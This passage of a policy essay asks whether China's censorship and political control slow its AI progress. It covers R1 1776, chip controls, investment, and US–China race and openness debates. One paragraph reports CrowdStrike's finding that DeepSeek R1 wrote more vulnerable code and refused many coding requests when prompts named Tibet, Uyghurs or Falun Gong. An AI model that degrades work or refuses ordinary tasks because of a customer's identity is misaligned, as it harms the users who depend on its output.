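The best evidence on mathematics and reasoning comes from an attempt to remove the censorship. The American company Perplexity retrained R1 on 40,000 sensitive prompts with factual answers and released it as R1 1776. The original censored about 85% of a set of sensitive questions and the new version none, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The two models' scores on three language and mathematics benchmarks differed by a few tenths of a percentage point. On AIME, the original scored 80.96% and the uncensored version 79.8%, a difference of about a third of a problem on a 30-problem test.

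Perplexity's *R1 1776* concludes that removing the censorship had no impact on core reasoning. If the censorship had been suppressing R1's mathematical ability, removing it might have raised the scores. But Perplexity changed the model only after DeepSeek had finished training it. If censored data had already weakened the model, training it on 40,000 answers about politics would probably not have fixed that.

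Coding is the one area where researchers have found evidence that censorship harms performance. The security company CrowdStrike tested R1 on 50 coding tasks, varying the description of the customer (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no political references and 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. When the customer was Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, R1 refused 45% of the requests, sometimes after planning the program in detail.

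Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked especially bad results. The company tested 121 descriptions with 250 replies each, so the Tibet result means about 68 flawed programs, against 48 at the usual rate. With that many comparisons, one or two differences of this size could arise by chance. The overall pattern is harder to dismiss because CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when its prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong. Even so, the extra flaws are tied to political words in the prompt, and R1's ordinary code was about as secure as that of a Western open model, which had flaws 16% of the time.

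None of these studies shows that censorship made a Chinese model worse at ordinary mathematics, coding or reasoning. A better test would be to train two small models from scratch, one on a full collection of text and the other on the same collection without the material Chinese censors remove, and then compare how well they do mathematics. This would not require a frontier laboratory's budget.

### Chips, money and the missing comparison

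Such an experiment would still test only the effect of the data, not how much founders' fear or a narrower research climate has held China back. There is no freer China to observe, and the obvious comparison, the United States, also differs from China in its access to chips and money.

The United States imposed export controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chinese companies have therefore built nearly all their chatbots under both censorship and chip restrictions, so there is no earlier period without chip restrictions for comparison. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the early controls had only a modest effect because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules.

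The effect may now be larger. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describes an American rule, in force since 19 November, that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. People familiar with the matter said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Z.AI has already delayed its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, that alone will not be evidence for Huang's argument.

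Differences in investment also complicate the comparison. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, against $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). These figures leave out state money, which matters more in China. A lag of a few months looks impressive given this difference, but it may not mean that political control has little effect on China's AI progress, because that control may be one reason why private investors stay away. If so, adjusting for investment would remove part of the effect that Huang's argument predicts.

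### When the state is the customer

Autocracy may have helped innovation in face recognition. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of local unrest in China, government purchases of AI and the software that AI firms produced. They found that local governments bought more face-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The firms that won the contracts then produced more software, for commercial customers as well as the government.

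This seriously challenges the view that repression always holds back technology. It is less of a challenge to Huang, who said in 2018 that AI was advancing in China because it suited the government's politics. The study also counts software products, which a firm can produce in large numbers without a new idea.

The result may not carry over to language models, because the state also censors chatbots. A police force that buys face recognition pays for the technology and can give the firm video for training its systems. Officials also buy language models, which could bring some of the same benefits, but the study cannot show whether these would outweigh the harm from censorship.

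### Careful autocracy

Jennifer Lind gives a broader explanation of China's success in her Asialink essay. She argues that China's leaders escaped a dilemma identified by the political scientist Samuel Huntington, in which the tools that keep autocrats in power also stifle innovation. They relied on subtler censorship and digital surveillance, opened universities and the private sector selectively, and spent heavily on research and education. Most of DeepSeek's engineers trained in China, and the country now ranks tenth in the Global Innovation Index.

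Huang has already given part of his reply, since his picture of reform-era China, with economic scope under political scale, is close to Lind's smart authoritarianism. The rest can only be inferred. He could say that DeepSeek's engineers learned from teachers and research networks that China built up before 2018, when he thinks the reform era ended, and that China is still benefiting from them. This is plausible but becomes less so each year, because a student who started a four-year degree in 2018 could have been working in a laboratory since 2022. Unless Huang specifies when those benefits should run out, no Chinese success can count as evidence against his theory.

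The Carnegie Endowment argues instead that Beijing changes course according to how strong it feels. The government regulated AI lightly from 2017 to early 2020. It then cracked down on technology companies, partly because many in the party believed that China had caught up with the United States. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 showed that China was still behind, and with the economy also weak, the government became more accommodating. Baidu and other companies lobbied against the draft rules on generative AI, and the economic planning agency was the second signatory of the milder final version.

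If this account is right, Beijing relaxes control when China falls behind, which limits the damage that control does. This could also help explain why China keeps catching up without taking a lasting lead, since success encourages the government to tighten control again. DeepSeek's breakthrough has made it harder to predict whether Beijing will tighten or relax control next. The Carnegie Endowment points out that technological confidence and economic growth are moving in opposite directions for the first time since 2017.

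The best reply on Huang's behalf, again inferred, is that a founder who has been through one crackdown will expect another, so a temporary relaxation will not restore the confidence to invest for the long term. The relaxation also did not extend to political speech. The Chinese models that refused most in Pan and Xu's study came out after the milder rules took effect, and R1 came out near the end of the period when Beijing was supposedly relaxing control.

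## What the argument implies for the US–China AI race

### The race narrative

Many people in Washington and Silicon Valley think the United States and China are in a race for AI supremacy that one of them will win. In one version of this view, China has the advantage because a centralised state can direct data, money and talent towards a single goal. Huang rejects a very similar explanation of China's economic growth.

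Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China, made the best-known case for China in the AI race in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. He argued that researchers had already made the main discoveries in deep learning, so the advantage would pass to whoever applied them best. He thought this favored China, which had plenty of data, aggressive entrepreneurs and a helpful government. Lee repeated the argument about two years after ChatGPT came out, in the People's Daily interview *人民日报专访李开复*. He said that Americans had invented some of the technology but that the Chinese were making it more efficient and practical, as they had done with mobile apps. He estimated that China was about seven years behind when ChatGPT appeared and had since come close to the best American models. Lee founded 01.AI, one of the companies whose models he was discussing.

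Lee's case depends at least as much on competition between companies as on the state, so Huang could accept much of it. Some recent accounts emphasise the state more. In The Washington Quarterly, Williams (2025) describes a competition lasting decades and examines Xi Jinping's strategy for making China the leading power in science and technology. An essay in American Affairs describes Chinese leaders organising "the many arms of the state" to support the AI industry, and suggests that they may be right about where AI will prove valuable. Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) calls Beijing's combination of control and innovation a historic challenge to the West.

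Some promoters of the race narrative also stood to gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that the technology companies Palantir and Scale AI won defence contracts while promoting it. Palantir's were worth up to $10 billion, and Scale received a $249 million deal in 2022. Their financial interest is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make those claims false.

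### What state power did for growth

In his ChinaTalk interview, Huang said that Xi and many Western observers "agree perfectly" about why China grew. Both credit infrastructure, the government's organisational ability and its power to use data and financial resources. Huang credits entrepreneurship, the private sector and globalisation. He says that when China fully embraced the statist view, its productivity collapsed, although GDP kept growing rapidly for a while.

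GDP can grow without productivity because a country can keep adding factories, roads and machines. Economists often estimate productivity growth as whatever growth remains after they account for capital and labour. If each has a weight of one half, the formula is:

output growth ≈ ½ × capital growth + ½ × labour growth + productivity growth

Suppose the capital stock grows by 10% a year and the labour force stays the same. Output should then grow by 5%. If it grows by only 4%, productivity is falling by 1% a year, even though 4% growth looks healthy.

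Huang gave no figures in the interview. Productivity growth also slowed in the United States and Europe after the mid-2000s, so statism is unlikely to be the only cause of China's slowdown. His point may also not apply to AI, because a government can waste money across the economy and still succeed in the industry it cares about most, as Huang allowed in his 2018 forecast. His objection is therefore strongest against the claim that China's growth record proves state direction works in general, and weaker against the narrower claim that the state can build data centres quickly.

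### Three policies from one argument

People who accept Huang's argument could still disagree about American policy. They could conclude that the United States should wait for China to stall, cut the foreign ties that supply China with scope, or keep those ties and protect its own scope.

Americans still have reason to worry about Chinese AI if Huang is right. His theory contains no timetable, and the first decline in his history of invention lasted about seven centuries, while Chinese models are now only months behind American ones. He is also pessimistic about China only "under the current policy model". He lists its entrepreneurs, human capital and global connections as strengths, and a change of policy could make better use of them. The Daily Economy's *China's AI Paradox*, which is not by Huang, could leave readers less worried because it describes the true contest as one of political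 culture, with computing power less central.

The case for containment usually rests on military concerns. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, wants the United States to restrict China's access to advanced chips and memory, the networks that link the chips, and knowledge about models. It argues that good controls delay China's frontier AI and raise its costs. This argument doesn't depend on Huang's claims about autocracy.

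If the aim is to weaken China, Huang's theory supports cutting research ties more than restricting chips. Chips are standard products that laboratories buy in bulk, so losing access to them mainly reduces scale. Visiting researchers and joint projects bring in ideas from outside the party's control. But Xi's government is already moving away from academic globalisation, and cutting ties would deprive Americans of ideas too.

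Export controls may also spur breakthroughs in the technologies they restrict, as Blanding and Wen (2026) warn in *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge*. Huang might reply, as he did about war, that demand does not create inventors. But China already has many capable AI researchers, and a chip shortage could give them good reason to look for more efficient methods.

Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, argues for openness. He says the United States has an exceptional "capture effect" because it attracts strong foreign students, brings them into its research networks and keeps many of them during their most productive years. He accepts that intellectual property theft is a real risk and supports tighter controls in sensitive areas with military uses.

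Evidence from the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage, supports his concern. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions reports that departures of China-born scientists from the United States rose by 75% after the programme began in 2018, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. In a survey of scientists of Chinese descent, 61% had considered leaving and 45% were avoiding federal grant applications. The Asian American Scholar Forum (2025), an advocacy group whose leaders include Huang, describes the survey as its own, so worried scientists may have been more likely to respond. The departures are stronger evidence, though Chinese recruitment and the pandemic could account for some of them.

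Openness also helps China, which is a problem for anyone who thinks only the two countries' relative position matters. Whether the exchange favours the United States depends on how many Chinese students stay and add to American research, and on what the others take home. But when a scientist under suspicion leaves the United States for China, the United States loses a researcher and China gains one.

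### Where Huang stands

Huang's public statements on science policy are closest to the case for openness. He was one of eight members of the MIT China Strategy Group, which published its recommendations in *University Engagement with China* (Lester, Tsai and colleagues, 2022). The group wanted clearer federal guidance on what research universities could do and share with China. It said the lack of consistent guidance was disrupting academic decisions, according to *Universities ‘Urgently’ Need Guidance on Research Collaboration With China, Professors Say* (Export Compliance Daily, 2022). Huang shared responsibility for the group's report, so not every sentence in it is necessarily his own view.

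In May 2023 Huang was one of 18 signatories of a letter to Science, *US "China initiatives" promote racial bias* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2023). He later wrote a memo for a Johns Hopkins report on how US–China tensions affect scientists. In the passages the Asian American Scholar Forum quotes, he advises Chinese American researchers to combine "transparency and compliance with advocacy and awareness", form alliances with other communities and discuss discrimination openly. The China Initiative has ended, and a spending law signed in January 2026 omitted language that could have revived it, according to the Forum's *Chemistry World Features AASF & Board Member Professor Gang Chen* (2026).

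Huang does not appear to have taken a public position on export controls for AI chips. His concern for Chinese American scientists does not show that he opposes the controls, because someone can oppose racial profiling in universities and still support restricting chip sales.

He has said much more about how Washington dealt with China after 1989. Presidents Bush and Clinton justified engagement partly on political grounds, at a time when other East Asian economies had recently become democracies. Huang told ChinaTalk that the policy then became all about business. American officials sought access for manufacturers such as General Motors and banks such as Goldman Sachs, but said little when Google left China or Beijing banned the New York Times. He thinks China would have had more political and ideological space if it had Google and Facebook as well as Baidu and Tencent.

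Huang also faults Washington for not demanding academic reciprocity. China had opened Confucius Institutes, which teach Chinese language and culture, at American universities. He says the United States should have insisted on its own institutes at Chinese universities, with the same freedoms, and on more balanced exchanges of scholars and students. He agrees with his host that Donald Trump deserves some credit for introducing reciprocity, but not for how he pursued it.

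It is unclear how much this would have achieved. Washington probably had the most leverage before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and Facebook did not exist until 2004. Google ran a Chinese search engine from 2006, but it censored the results until 2010. An American company offering a chatbot in China today would also have to choose between censoring it and staying out, since China's generative AI rules would apply to it.

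Huang sees engagement as asymmetrical, because China can choose to disengage but a democracy, once engaged, cannot really do so. The chip controls suggest that this claim is too strong, since the United States has disengaged from at least one important trade. When the interview turned to Xinjiang, where China has repressed the Uyghurs, Huang said he had no clear view on whether to keep engaging or stop altogether. He said the decision was harder because China had become even more politically controlled. He did think the two countries had to collaborate in some areas.

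### Winning without inventing

China could trail the United States in invention and still gain more from AI. Huang concedes that China has scale, and many of the economic benefits of a general-purpose technology come from using it.

Suppose an advance would be worth $10 billion a month to either country if every business used it. American firms get it immediately, and 20% of them use it. Chinese firms get it seven months later (the average lag Epoch AI found between the two countries' models), and 40% of them use it. After 14 months each country has gained $28 billion, and from then on China is ahead. If the adoption rates were reversed, China would never catch up.

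The example leaves out the possibility that an early lead makes the next advance easier. Transformer reports that the Biden administration's chip restrictions partly reflected a belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, would gain irreversible dominance. If that belief is correct, seven months could matter enormously. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a powerful tool and are not aiming for AGI. The two governments may therefore disagree about what counts as winning.

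Huang Ping, who teaches at the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus, thinks China should accept this difference and build on it. In the 2025 essay that Sinification translated, he argues that China is weak at original breakthroughs (going "from 0 to 1") but strong at scaling and commercialising them (going "from 1 to 10"), because Chinese scholarship has traditionally valued useful knowledge over knowledge for its own sake. He thinks "not losing" the AI contest would be enough for China, while America wants to win it.

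Huang concludes from this that China should not overinvest in basic research, because foreign governments can block its access to technologies but not to the science behind them. He wants hospitals, schools, transport systems and state-owned companies to serve as customers for AI firms and give them feedback, while market competition determines which technologies succeed. He also wants local governments to have more freedom to experiment, and China to stay open to foreign partners even if other countries do not reciprocate. Beijing has adopted part of this programme. In 2025, China's leaders encouraged local governments to speed up AI deployment in critical infrastructure, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

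Yasheng Huang would probably like the local experiments and open markets more than the reasoning behind them. He describes imperial China as good at inventing things but poor at taking them to market, almost the reverse of the tradition Huang Ping describes. The two accounts are compatible only if one distinguishes between practical inventions and pure science, as Huang Ping does, and also between making useful devices and selling them widely.

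Scale in Yasheng Huang's sense also does not guarantee that AI will spread. A factory can make a million identical batteries, but a hospital and a shipping company need to use a language model differently, and their staff have to work out how. An essay in China Leadership Monitor argues that China faces a significant "AI implementation gap", citing its limited adoption of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled practitioners. If that is right, China may need more scope even to deploy AI, which is supposed to be its strength.

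In an interview that CSET translated as *The Scientists Most Needed Today*, the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo sees DeepSeek as an example of China's historic strength in putting new technologies to wide practical use. Yet he recommends more scope, at least inside the laboratory, because he wants academic programmes to copy the company's small teams of young researchers, who work largely without supervision.

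Huang Ping's strategy also depends on other countries continuing to share what they discover. Universities still publish most basic science, but leading AI companies keep many of their methods secret, as OpenAI did with how it trained o1.
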